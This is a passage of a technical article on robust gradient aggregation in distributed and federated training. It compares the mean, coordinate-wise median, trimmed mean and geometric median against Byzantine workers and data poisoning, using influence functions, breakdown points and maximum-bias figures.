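# Robust gradient aggregation and per-example clipping as bounded-influence estimation

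## Averaging gradients when some of them are corrupted

Robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model when some of the gradients used in each training step may be wrong. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction in many thousands of small steps. The gradient for each step is nearly always an average over many examples, and often over many machines. Averaging is efficient when every contribution is sound, but a single bad contribution, if large enough, can move the average anywhere. Averages of ordinary measurements have the same problem, and most of the vocabulary for describing it and several of the remedies come from robust statistics, a theory that Peter Huber and Frank Hampel began in the 1960s.

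### One round of training

Take a model whose d parameters form a vector θ. A number n of machines, the workers, share the computation, and a central server coordinates them in rounds. At the start of round t the server sends the current parameters θₜ to every worker. Worker i draws b examples from its training data, computes for each one the gradient of the loss (the number that measures the model's error), averages these b gradients and sends back the result, gᵢ. The server then applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n vectors into one, and updates the parameters:

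θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here the step size γ is a small positive number. The next round starts from θₜ₊₁. In ordinary training, F is the plain average or a variant of it.

Training should reduce the loss averaged over all the data, and the gradient of that average is the average of the per-example gradients. Computing this full gradient would take a pass through the whole data set at every step, so each worker returns an estimate from a small random sample instead. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that honest workers draw their examples independently from the same data. Each honest worker's gᵢ then equals the full gradient in expectation, and averaging n of them divides the variance of the random error by n. With 100 honest workers, the typical error is a tenth of a single worker's. An aggregation rule is therefore an estimator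 of a mean from n noisy observations. The same estimation problem arises within each worker, which averages the gradients of its b examples.

Federated training keeps this scheme but uses the data owners' own devices, such as phones and personal computers, as worker machines (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*). The data stay on the device. A device often takes several gradient steps before it reports, and then sends the total change in its parameters instead of a gradient. Because different people have different data, even honest devices send vectors with different expectations (the literature calls this heterogeneity), and the sensible target becomes the average over the honest devices. The server cannot inspect the data, so it cannot directly check that a vector it receives is the gradient of anything.

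### What a corrupted worker can send

Hardware faults can corrupt gradients even when no one is attacking the system. In silent data corruption, a fault produces a wrong result without raising an error. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during a 54-day stretch of pre-training to it, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). Some of these faults are no worse than ordinary numerical noise. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that others cause spikes in the loss or a lasting drift in the parameters, in language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes large deviations that fade as training continues and others that bias later updates and cause lasting harm, so the size of the immediate error is a poor guide to the damage.

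Nobody can list every such fault in advance, so the theory considers the worst case, in which a faulty worker can send any vector. Such a worker is called Byzantine, a name that comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computers. In the model that Blanchard and colleagues use, Byzantine workers can also act together and choose their vectors based on the aggregation rule and the honest workers' vectors.

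Data poisoning is a narrower kind of corruption, in which the worker computes its gradient correctly but from data that somebody has altered. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) point out in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that whether an attacker can do more than this depends largely on who computes the gradients. In centralised training, the participants supply examples and the learner computes the gradients, so a bad participant can only poison the data. In federated training, the participants supply the gradients, so a bad participant can send any vector. Images can produce only a small subset of these vectors, because a small colour image from CIFAR10, a standard test set, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, while the gradient of a modern network has millions of entries.

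For some models, we can also bound how large a poisoned gradient gets. Take softmax regression, a linear classifier that gives each class k a probability pₖ. For an example with input a, the part of the gradient for class k is (pₖ − 1)·a if k is the label and pₖ·a if it is not. Changing the label therefore alters two of these parts, each by the length of a, so the whole gradient moves by exactly √2 times that length, whichever new label the attacker picks. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound for whole workers. With K classes and non-negative inputs, the distance between a label-poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average is at most 2√K times the length of the largest average input. An attacker who can also alter the inputs can exceed that bound, unless something else, such as the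 fixed range of pixel values, keeps the inputs small.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much easier learning is when the adversary can only poison data, and the answer depends on what one measures. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the loss on the honest workers' data for a class of smooth problems. Poisoned data alone force an error that grows with f/n, the corrupted share of the workers, and with the heterogeneity of the honest workers. A method using the trimmed mean keeps the error to the same order even when corrupted workers send arbitrary vectors, so by this measure the stronger adversary can increase the error by at most a constant factor.

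*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proves, however, that Byzantine workers can harm performance on unseen data strictly more than any poisoning can once a third or more of the workers are corrupted, at least for convex losses and the rule they analysed. A Byzantine worker can react to what it sees during training, whereas a poisoner in their model commits to a data set beforehand. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) had reduced every gradient attack to poisoning in personalised federated learning, but Boudou and colleagues object that this result covers only plain averaging. Bouaziz and colleagues removed the difference in timing by letting the poisoner revise its examples at every step. Poisoning was still less effective overall, though at its worst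 it too could make a neural network useless.

A guarantee against Byzantine workers covers poisoning as well, which is a good reason to start from the unrestricted case.

### Why the average fails

In an example with one parameter and seven workers, five honest workers send gradients of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.0. If the two corrupted workers both send 100, the mean of all seven is (5.0 + 200)/7 ≈ 29.3. If both send a million, it is 285,715, and larger values can move the mean without limit.

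A corrupted worker can do better than make the mean large, because it can choose the mean. Suppose one of the two sends a harmless 1.0 and the other wants the aggregate to be −1, which would move the parameter the wrong way by as much as the honest gradients would have moved it the right way. The other six values sum to 6.0, so it sends 7 × (−1) − 6.0 = −13, and the mean is −1 exactly. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general statement. Let the aggregation rule be any fixed linear combination

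F(g₁, …, gₙ) = λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ

with no weight equal to zero, and let u be any vector. If worker n is corrupted and sends

gₙ = (u − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

then F equals u. Weighting workers by the amount of their data, or by how far the server trusts them, does not help. A small weight only means that the worker has to send a longer vector. A weight of zero would work, but to assign it the server would need to know already which worker is corrupted.

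The attacker may also send moderate values. If both corrupted workers send 1.2, the mean is (5.0 + 2.4)/7 ≈ 1.06. Each corrupted value equals an honest one, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the seven numbers. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round. Yin and colleagues warn that moderate values from only a few machines can still reduce performance considerably. A useful account of robustness has to cover both attacks, and the classical measures cover them unequally.

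### Four measures of robustness

Let P be the distribution of the honest gradients and T(P) the value of the estimator when the gradients follow P. For the mean, T(P) is the expectation μ.

The *influence function* is the rate at which the estimate changes when an infinitesimal share of the data moves to a point x. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, give the usual definition, with δₓ for a distribution that puts all its weight on x:

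IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) of [T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)] / ε

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence function as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. The contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx, which differs from μ by ε(x − μ), so IF(x) = x − μ. A point twice as far from μ therefore has twice the effect. Because the mean is linear, the derivative gives the exact shift even when the corrupted share is large. Two workers in seven at 100 shift the estimate by 2/7 × 99 ≈ 28.3, which is the 29.3 found above minus the honest mean of 1.0.

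The *gross-error sensitivity* of an estimator is the largest size of its influence function over all points x. An estimator has bounded influence when this number is finite. For the mean it is infinite, because the influence function is x − μ, which can be arbitrarily large.

Many estimators solve an equation of the form ψ(g₁, m) + … + ψ(gₙ, m) = 0 for the estimate m, where ψ is called the score function. The mean is one such estimator, with ψ(g, m) = g − m. Marusic and colleagues recall that, under mild conditions, the influence function of such an estimator is the score function times a fixed matrix. A bounded score therefore gives bounded influence. In training, the gradient of one example's loss serves as the score, and per-example clipping bounds it by limiting its length.

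The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move the estimate without limit. Hampel introduced it in 1968, and Donoho and Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather recount this history in *The Breakdown Point*. In the finite version, the breakdown point is the smallest m/n for which replacing m of the n inputs with arbitrary values can send the estimate to infinity. Replacing one input is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which is 1/7 with seven workers and approaches zero as n grows. In the population version, the mean's breakdown point is exactly zero, because corrupting any positive fraction of the distribution can move the mean without limit.

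No reasonable estimator of location can tolerate corruption in half of its inputs. If half of the workers are corrupted, they can send copies of the honest gradients with the same huge vector added to each. The server then receives two groups of equal size and shape, and there is no way to tell from the gradients which group is honest.

The *maximum bias* is the largest distance by which a given fraction ε of corrupted inputs can move the estimate:

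B(ε) = sup over Q of ‖T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P)‖

where Q ranges over all distributions. For the mean the distance is ε times the distance between the mean of Q and μ. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, makes the same calculation to show that contamination can bias the mean arbitrarily. B(ε) is infinite for every ε above zero.

That last value rests on the assumption that a corrupted worker can send anything. If instead its gradient must lie within a distance A of the honest mean, the average moves by at most εA. Peng and colleagues studied one such case, label poisoning, and found that when the honest workers' data differ strongly from one another, the plain mean has a better guarantee than the robust rules they examined. The bound for the trimmed mean, for instance, has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 5.4 when two of seven workers are corrupted.

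Their experiments partly support this. With ten workers, one of which had flipped labels, the mean gave the best accuracy when each honest worker held a single class of images. When they spread the data evenly, the mean did visibly worse than the other methods on softmax regression. The case against averaging is thus strongest when workers compute their own gradients, or when we cannot bound the gradient that a bad example produces.

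### Where the measures part company

Bounded influence and a high breakdown point are different properties, but they coincide in one important case. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that for estimates of a single number, a bounded, nondecreasing score derived from a symmetric loss gives a breakdown point of one half. In several dimensions, a bounded score is generally not enough, as Marusic and colleagues note. Outside this class of estimators, one property can hold without the other even for single numbers.

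A trimmed mean that drops the largest and smallest of the seven workers' values has bounded influence, but two corrupted workers break it. If one corrupted worker sends 100 and the other sends 1.0, the trimmed mean is 1.04, and raising the 100 to a million doesn't change it. If both send 100, only one of those values is dropped, and the mean of the remaining 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 is 20.84.

The median, the middle value, can show the reverse. Suppose half of the honest gradients are spread evenly between −2 and −1 and the other half between 1 and 2, as might happen when two groups of users want different things from a model. The median is 0, taking the midpoint of the gap. If a thousandth of the data is moved to 3, the median jumps to 1.001, a shift about a thousand times the share moved. This ratio grows without bound as the share shrinks, so the gross-error sensitivity is infinite.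 Yet the median stays between −2 and 2 as long as fewer than half of the inputs are corrupted, so the breakdown point is one half.

Rules that select a subset of the gradients can react just as abruptly to their honest inputs. Boudou and colleagues construct an example with three workers and a rule that averages the two closest values. The gradients are 0, −1 and 0.99, so the closest pair is 0 and 0.99, with average 0.495. If the first worker's value changes from 0 to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, with average −0.505, so a change of 0.01 in one honest gradient reverses the step.

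Neither property determines the size of a finite shift. The influence function is a slope at ε = 0, and the trimmed mean above shows that extrapolating from it can be very inaccurate when two workers in seven are corrupted. The breakdown point is only the corrupted fraction at which the shift becomes infinite. With both corrupted workers at 100, the median of the seven values is 1.1, a shift of 0.1. If all seven values are multiplied by a thousand, the shift becomes 100, but the breakdown point stays the same. In the extreme case, a server that ignores its workers and always outputs zero has zero influence and never breaks down, but it also learns nothing. Yin and colleagues mention this as the rule no attacker can affect.

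The maximum bias gives the finite shift. For well-behaved estimators, when it is plotted against ε, the slope at the origin is the gross-error sensitivity, and the curve reaches infinity at the breakdown point. Two estimators can have the same sensitivity and breakdown point but very different maximum biases at values of ε between zero and the breakdown point. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) notes that this curve can be calculated only for some estimators and distributions, which is probably one reason papers quote breakdown points much more often.

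For finite samples, Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, study the largest shift in an estimate that an attacker can force by changing m of the n observations. They also ask how many observations the attacker must change to move the estimate by a chosen amount η. For the mean, the answer is one, whatever η is. The usual related quantity for gradients is the robustness coefficient κ, which compares the worst squared error with the spread of the honest gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) uses κ* for the exact value of this coefficient for a given aggregation rule.

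Since every fixed linear rule fails, a replacement for the average has to be non-linear. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values separately for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the n gradients. Median-of-means splits the gradients into groups, averages each group, and takes a median of the group averages. Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the one with the lowest score. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) describes MultiKrum as averaging several of the lowest scorers. Per-example clipping shrinks each example's gradient to a length of at most C before averaging, and centred clipping does the same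 to each gradient's difference from a current guess of the mean. Filtering finds the direction along which the gradients vary most and removes or down-weights those that lie far out along it.

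## Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The most direct replacements for the average handle each of the d parameters separately. For each parameter, the server sorts the n values that the workers sent. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values when n is even. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest βn and the smallest βn values, for a chosen β between 0 and ½, and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n. It equals the plain average when β = 0 and approaches the median as β approaches ½. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) also covers a version that removes different numbers of values from the two ends, but there is little reason to trim one end more without knowing which way an attacker will push the values.

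The server then joins the d results into one vector. Because it sorts the workers' values separately for each parameter, it may discard a worker's value for one parameter and keep that worker's value for another.

### The seven workers again

If the two corrupted workers in the earlier example both send 100, the sorted list is 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 100, 100, and the median is the fourth value, 1.1. The median is also 1.1 if they both send 1.2, or any other values of at least 1.1. If they both send values of at most 0.9, the median falls to 0.9. Two corrupted workers can therefore move the median at most 0.1 from the honest value of 1.0, but sending 1.2 moves it as far as sending 100. The mean is far less accurate than the median when both workers send 100, but more accurate when both send 1.2, which raises it only to 1.06.

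A way of computing the median without sorting shows why the size of the lie doesn't matter. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses a binary search. The participants count how many of them hold a number at or below a trial value. If the count reaches a majority, they try a lower value, and otherwise a higher one. A corrupted participant can lie, but its answer is only a yes or a no, so the lie changes the count by at most one. The protocol was tested with up to a million participants, with random noise added to each count to protect privacy. Its cryptography requires that fewer than a quarter of the participants be corrupted, while the median alone would tolerate any fraction below half.

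Trimming two values from each end gives the same answers as the median in this example. The server keeps 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.1, whether the corrupted pair sent 100 or 1.2. Trimming only one value from each end would keep one of the 100s.

Ruiz-Gazen (2011), in *Robust Statistics: A Functional Approach*, gives an example in which trimming slightly too little distorts the trimmed mean. Twelve of her fifteen numbers lie between 0.9 and 3.1, and the other three are −9.8, 50.9 and 99.1. The mean is 11.0 and the median 2.5. Trimming two values from each end gives 2.2. Trimming 10% from each end removes only one and a half values, so 50.9 keeps half its weight and raises the result to 4.2. Choosing β therefore requires an upper bound on the share of corrupted workers, whereas the median has no such parameter to set.

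### Influence functions and efficiency

Suppose a small share ε of the data moves to a point x well above the honest median m. The new median m′ has half of all the data below it, and all of that half is honest. Since only a share 1 − ε of the data is still honest, a fraction 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the honest distribution has to lie below m′, which is about ½ + ε/2. The median must therefore move past an extra ε/2 of honest probability. If p(m) is the density of the honest gradients at m, this takes a distance of ε/(2p(m)). Dividing by ε, and treating points below m in the same way, gives the influence function

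IF(x) = sign(x − m) / (2p(m))

where the sign is +1 above m and −1 below it. The distance from x to m does not appear. What matters is how densely the honest gradients are packed around their own median. In the earlier example of two groups of users with a gap between them, p(m) is zero, which is why the influence was infinite there. For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, p(m) is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the gross-error sensitivity is σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ.

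For the trimmed mean of a symmetric distribution, let q be the distance from the centre m to the trimming quantile, the value that a share β of the honest gradients exceeds. The influence function is

IF(x) = (x − m, capped at ±q) / (1 − 2β)

A corrupted value beyond the cut still has influence, even though the server discards it, because the server discards a fixed number of values. The corrupted value takes one of the discarded places at the top, so an honest value that would have been discarded stays in. If a share ε moves far out to the right, an extra ε(1 − β) of honest data near +q stays in at the top, and an extra εβ of honest data near −q drops out at the bottom. These changes raise the sum of the retained values by εq, and dividing by the retained share 1 − 2β gives the formula. For a Gaussian and 10% trimming, q is 1.28σ, and the sensitivity is 1.28σ/0.8 ≈ 1.60σ. Lighter trimming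 increases the sensitivity, which grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The influence function also determines how precise an estimator is when no worker is corrupted. For large n, the variance of the estimate is the average of IF(x)² over the honest distribution, divided by n. For the mean this is σ²/n. For the median, IF(x)² equals (π/2)σ² at every x, so the variance is about 1.57σ²/n. The median's efficiency, which is the mean's variance divided by the median's, is therefore 2/π, or about 64%. The median of 100 honest workers' gradients is about as precise as the average of 64.

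The median loses this much efficiency when the noise is Gaussian, but with other noise it may lose none. Ruiz-Gazen points out that for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median is twice as efficient as the mean. The trimmed mean lies between the mean and the median. At 10% trimming, its Gaussian efficiency is about 94%, much higher than the median's.

### Breakdown points

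An attacker can push the median of n values without limit only by controlling the middle position, which takes (n + 1)/2 corrupted workers when n is odd, or four out of seven. The breakdown point approaches ½ as n grows. A trimmed mean that removes k values from each end breaks once k + 1 workers are corrupted, because one of their values then survives the trimming. Its breakdown point is (k + 1)/n, which approaches β, the fraction trimmed from each end, as n grows.

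Peter Rousseeuw's 2019 lecture slides, *Robust Statistics Part 1*, compare the trimmed mean with Huber's estimator of location, which keeps every value but caps its deviation from the estimate at some threshold. The estimate is the point at which the capped deviations sum to zero. If the threshold equals q, the two estimators have the same influence function, and hence the same efficiency. Yet Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of one half, while that of the 25% trimmed mean is only one quarter. (The slides put the efficiency of 25% trimming at 95%, but the variance formula above gives about 84%.) The two estimators respond in the same way to an infinitesimal corruption, and differ only when enough workers are corrupted to fill all the trimmed places.

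### Maximum bias for one parameter

The calculation that gave the median's influence function also gives its maximum bias, if we leave out the approximation for small ε. For Gaussian gradients,

B(ε) = σ Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. This is about 0.14σ when a tenth of the workers are corrupted and 0.32σ when a fifth are. Extrapolating from the influence function would give 1.25σε, which is 0.13σ and 0.25σ. At ε = 0.4 the extrapolation gives 0.50σ and the true figure is 0.97σ.

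An attacker can achieve this with inconspicuous values. If a tenth of the workers are corrupted, they produce the full shift by sending any values more than 0.14σ above the honest mean. Nearly half of the honest workers also send values at least that high, so no test on a single parameter in a single round could identify the corrupted ones.

Still, Rousseeuw's slides state that for Gaussian data and any ε, the median has the smallest maximum bias of all estimators that shift along with the data. To see why, take two Gaussians with centres at −B and +B and the same σ, and at each point take the higher of their two densities, multiplied by 1 − ε. The area under this curve is 2(1 − ε)Φ(B/σ), which equals 1 exactly when B is the maximum bias given above. The curve is then a probability density, and corrupting a share ε of the data from either Gaussian can produce it. A server therefore cannot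 tell from the data whether the honest mean is −B or +B, and any single number it returns is at least B away from one of them.

The worst case for the trimmed mean also occurs when all the corrupted values are far out on one side, because raising a value never lowers the result. The following figures are for Gaussian gradients and many workers.

| Rule | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Maximum bias at ε = 0.1 | Maximum bias at ε = 0.2 |
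|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 0 | 100% | infinite | infinite |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 1.60σ | 0.1 | 94% | 0.21σ | infinite |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.25 | 1.35σ | 0.25 | 84% | 0.15σ | 0.37σ |
| Median | 1.25σ | 0.5 | 64% | 0.14σ | 0.32σ |

Setting β equal to the corrupted share is just enough to prevent breakdown, but with a tenth of the workers corrupted, the trimmed mean allows about 1.5 times as much bias as the median. These figures are for a single parameter, and the shifts add up over d parameters. According to *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020), the coordinate-wise median's maximum bias for a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions is of order ε√d, while the best possible is of order ε.

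### Error rates for many workers with many examples

Each honest worker averages the gradients of b examples, so the spread σ of the workers' gradients is s/√b, where s is the spread of single-example gradients. Using a hundred times as many examples per worker therefore reduces the maximum bias tenfold. This suggests that the error should have one part proportional to ε/√b, caused by corruption, and another proportional to 1/√(nb), the ordinary sampling error from nb examples.

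In their 2018 paper, Yin and colleagues proved that no method can do better than this, and that the trimmed mean achieves it. In their setting each worker holds b fixed examples, all from the same distribution, and computes its gradient from them in every round. For losses that are strongly convex (shaped like a bowl whose curvature never falls below some positive value), the final distance from the best parameters is, up to logarithmic factors,

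trimmed mean: ε/√b + 1/√(nb)

median: ε/√b + 1/√(nb) + 1/b

any method: at least ε/√b + 1/√(nb)

The lower bound comes from the problem of estimating the mean of a Gaussian when each worker is corrupted with probability ε. The second term drops below the first once the number of workers n exceeds about 1/ε², which is 100 when a tenth of the workers are corrupted. Beyond that, adding workers helps little if the corrupted share stays the same, whereas adding examples per worker reduces both terms.

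The upper bound for the median requires the gradients to have bounded variance and skewness. The upper bound for the trimmed mean requires the tails of the gradients to fall off at least exponentially fast, and β to be at least ε and at most a constant multiple of ε.

The stronger assumption, exponential tails, keeps the range of the honest values short, while with heavy tails the most extreme of many honest values may be far from the rest. The range has to be short because corrupted values that survive the trimming can lie anywhere inside it, as later attacks exploited. If at most βn workers are corrupted, the surviving values cannot lie outside the range, because more than βn corrupted values would then have to lie on the same side of it.

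The theorem for the median also requires √(d·log(1 + nbL̂D)/(n(1 − ε))) to be less than ½, where L̂ measures how fast the gradients can change and D is the diameter of the region that the parameters may occupy. In practice this means more than four honest workers for every parameter, and hardly any federated system for a neural network comes close. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound has a factor of d, which the formula above leaves out. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the dependence on d explicitly, and the bounds for both rules grow faster with d than the lower bound does. The claim that these rules are optimal therefore covers only how the error depends on ε, n and b for a fixed number of parameters.

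### Where the extra 1/b comes from

The median of the workers' gradients estimates the median of their distribution, which differs from the mean when the distribution is skewed. This difference can matter even when every worker is honest.

Suppose we look only at a classifier's constant term for class k. Class k makes up 1% of the data, and the model currently gives it a probability of 0.005 on every example. By the softmax formula from the previous section, with the input equal to 1, the gradient is −0.995 for an example of class k and 0.005 for any other example. The average is −0.005, so training should raise the probability of class k. But a worker with 50 examples has about a 60% chance of holding none from class k, in which case it sends 0.005. With many such workers, the median is 0.005, and the step lowers the probability of class k. The 10% trimmed mean is about −0.0024, which has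 the right sign but is about half the right size. With 1,000 examples per worker, the median is −0.005, because the typical worker holds ten examples of class k and sends that value.

The averages become more symmetric as b grows, and Yin and colleagues use the Berry–Esseen theorem to say how quickly. The theorem bounds the difference between the distribution function of a standardised average of b independent values and the Gaussian one by 0.4748·S/√b, where S is the absolute skewness, the mean of |X − μ|³ divided by the cube of the standard deviation. An error of this size in the distribution function moves the median by a similar number of standard deviations. A worker's average has standard deviation s/√b, so the shift is of order S·s/b. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the median of averages of b values is about 1 − 1/(3b), which is 0.967 for b = 10 and 0.997 for b = 100.

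More workers can't remove this error, because the honest averages are all skewed in the same direction. It is no larger than the sampling error 1/√(nb) when b is at least n, so it matters little in a data centre with a few dozen machines and large batches. With thousands of phones that hold a few dozen examples each, it may be the largest of the three terms. The bound is pessimistic for symmetric distributions. Their median equals their mean, so there is no shift, but S is never below 1, so the bound still allows for one.

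Trimming also shifts the estimate when the distribution is skewed, as the classifier example shows. This shift shrinks with β, and the corruption term in Yin and colleagues' analysis, β/√b, accounts for it. When β is zero, the trimmed mean is the ordinary mean. If β is 0.1, the β/√b term remains even when no worker is corrupted, so an overcautious choice of β loosens the bound.

Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, later used both rules in a method designed to reduce communication rounds. In each round, one machine, which they assume to be honest, solves a full optimisation problem on its own data and uses the median or trimmed mean of all the gradients to correct for information missing from its data. Their error rates depend on ε, n and b in the same way, including the 1/b term for the median, which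 they also attribute to skewness.

### The 2018 experiments

Yin and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which they divided randomly and equally among the workers. The corrupted workers replaced every label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9. They then computed their gradients correctly from the altered data, so the values they sent were moderate rather than extreme.

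The first model was a logistic regression trained by 40 workers, two of them corrupted. Plain averaging gave an accuracy of 88.0% on test images without corruption and 76.8% with it. Under corruption, the median gave 87.2% and the trimmed mean with β = 0.05 gave 86.9%. The second model was a convolutional network trained by ten workers, one of them corrupted. Each worker used a random tenth of its data in each round. Plain averaging gave 94.3% without corruption and 77.3% with it. Under corruption, the median gave 87.4% and the trimmed mean with β = 0.1 gave 90.7%.

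In another test, ten workers each fully trained a logistic regression model on their own data, and the server combined the finished models once. One worker's data had random labels. Averaging the models gave 83.7% accuracy and taking their coordinate-wise median gave 89.0%, compared with 91.8% for averaging without corruption. The paper's guarantee for this one-round method covers only quadratic losses, so it does not apply to logistic regression.

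These 2018 results showed that two simple rules could recover much of the accuracy lost to a few bad workers. They are weaker evidence for the theorems. The logistic regression has nearly 8,000 parameters and only 40 workers, so the condition on the number of workers in the median's theorem fails by a wide margin. Flipped labels are also a much milder attack than the arbitrary vectors that the theorems allow. The tables do not include the median or the trimmed mean without corruption, so we can't tell how much of the convolutional network's drop from 94.3% to 87.4% came from the corrupted worker and how much from using the median of ten noisy gradients instead of their average.

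Dividing the images randomly probably also favoured the robust rules, because it made the honest workers' data similar. Peng and colleagues found that the plain mean did better in experiments where the honest workers' data differed.

### Dependence on the choice of axes

Suppose three honest workers, each with data about a different task, send the gradients (10, −1, −1), (−1, 10, −1) and (−1, −1, 10). Their mean is (8/3, 8/3, 8/3). Each coordinate has the values −1, −1 and 10, so the coordinate-wise median is (−1, −1, −1), which points in the opposite direction to the mean. Its inner product with each worker's gradient is −8, so a small training step based on it raises the loss of all three workers. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives the same result. Larger batches would not help, because the gradients differ by task and not just through random sampling.

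The result changes if we use different axes for the same three vectors. Suppose the new axes are perpendicular and point along (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2). All three gradients have the same coordinate along the first new axis, so the median keeps it. Taking medians along the other two axes and converting back to the original coordinates gives (4.5, 4.5, −1). A step based on this vector lowers the average loss, although it still raises the third worker's loss. The mean is (8/3, 8/3, 8/3) whichever axes we use.

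Under both rules, rescaling one coordinate of the gradients rescales its median or trimmed mean by the same factor and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. The choice of axes becomes a problem only when new axes mix the parameters. In a neural network, the axes are the parameters the designer chose, and many of them may concern only a few workers. When fewer than half of the workers have examples that involve a parameter, such as one that belongs to a rare word, more than half of its gradient values are zero, so the median is zero and the parameter never moves. An aggregation rule that depends only on the distances between whole gradients would at least give the same answer in every set of rotated axes, because rotation leaves distances unchanged.

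## Geometric median and median-of-means

The geometric median uses nothing but distances. It is the point m that minimises

‖g₁ − m‖ + … + ‖gₙ − m‖

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the gradients. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the average instead, as Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. It need not equal any of the gradients, and it is unique unless they all lie on one line.

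The geometric median differs from the coordinate-wise median for the three workers who sent (10, −1, −1), (−1, 10, −1) and (−1, −1, 10). Their gradients form an equilateral triangle, so the geometric median is its centre, (8/3, 8/3, 8/3), which is also the mean. The coordinate-wise median, (−1, −1, −1), lies outside the triangle. A geometric median can always be chosen as a weighted average of its inputs. This matters in *Robust Score Matching* (2025), where the inputs are the coefficients of a loss function, because taking the median of each coefficient separately can produce a function with no minimum.

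The result still depends on how each parameter is scaled. If we multiply one coordinate of every gradient by a thousand, that coordinate dominates the distances, and the result can change in the other coordinates too.

### Equal pulls

Setting the derivative of the total distance to zero gives the estimating equation

(g₁ − m)/‖g₁ − m‖ + … + (gₙ − m)/‖gₙ − m‖ = 0

Each term is a vector of length 1 that points from m towards a gradient. We can think of each gradient as pulling m towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. At the geometric median the pulls cancel. (If m coincides with one of the gradients, the condition is that the other pulls add up to a vector of length at most 1.)

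Suppose that a third of the workers send (−1, 0), another third send (1, 0), and the rest are corrupted and send (0, 1000). The geometric median is (0, 0.58), where the directions to the three points are 120° apart. It would be the same if the corrupted workers sent (0, 2) or (0, 1,000,000), because the direction to their point would not change. However, the second coordinate of every honest gradient is 0, and the coordinate-wise median would also have 0 there. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) uses a triangle like this one to prove that the geometric median can fall outside the region spanned by the honest gradients.

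The score function is a unit vector, so it is bounded. Cardot, Cénac and Zitt (2011), in *Efficient and fast estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces*, use the corresponding influence function:

IF(x) = Γ⁻¹ (x − m)/‖x − m‖, where Γ = E[(I − uuᵀ)/‖g − m‖]

Here g is an honest gradient, u is the unit vector from m towards it, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix Γ measures how quickly the total pull changes as m moves. Moving m straight towards a gradient doesn't change that gradient's pull, but moving sideways does, and the effect is larger when the gradient is close. The gross-error sensitivity is at most 1/c, where c is the smallest eigenvalue of Γ. This bound is finite only if the honest gradients don't all lie on one line. If they do, the geometric median is an ordinary median along that line, and a gap in the middle of the data can make the sensitivity infinite.

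The same matrix gives the variance of the estimate when no worker is corrupted. For Gaussian gradients with equal spread σ in all directions, the geometric median's efficiency is 79% with two parameters and 95% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of parameters d grows. The coordinate-wise median's efficiency stays at 64%. But the geometric median's sensitivity also grows with d, from 1.60σ with two parameters to 3.24σ with ten.

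### Why it survives any minority

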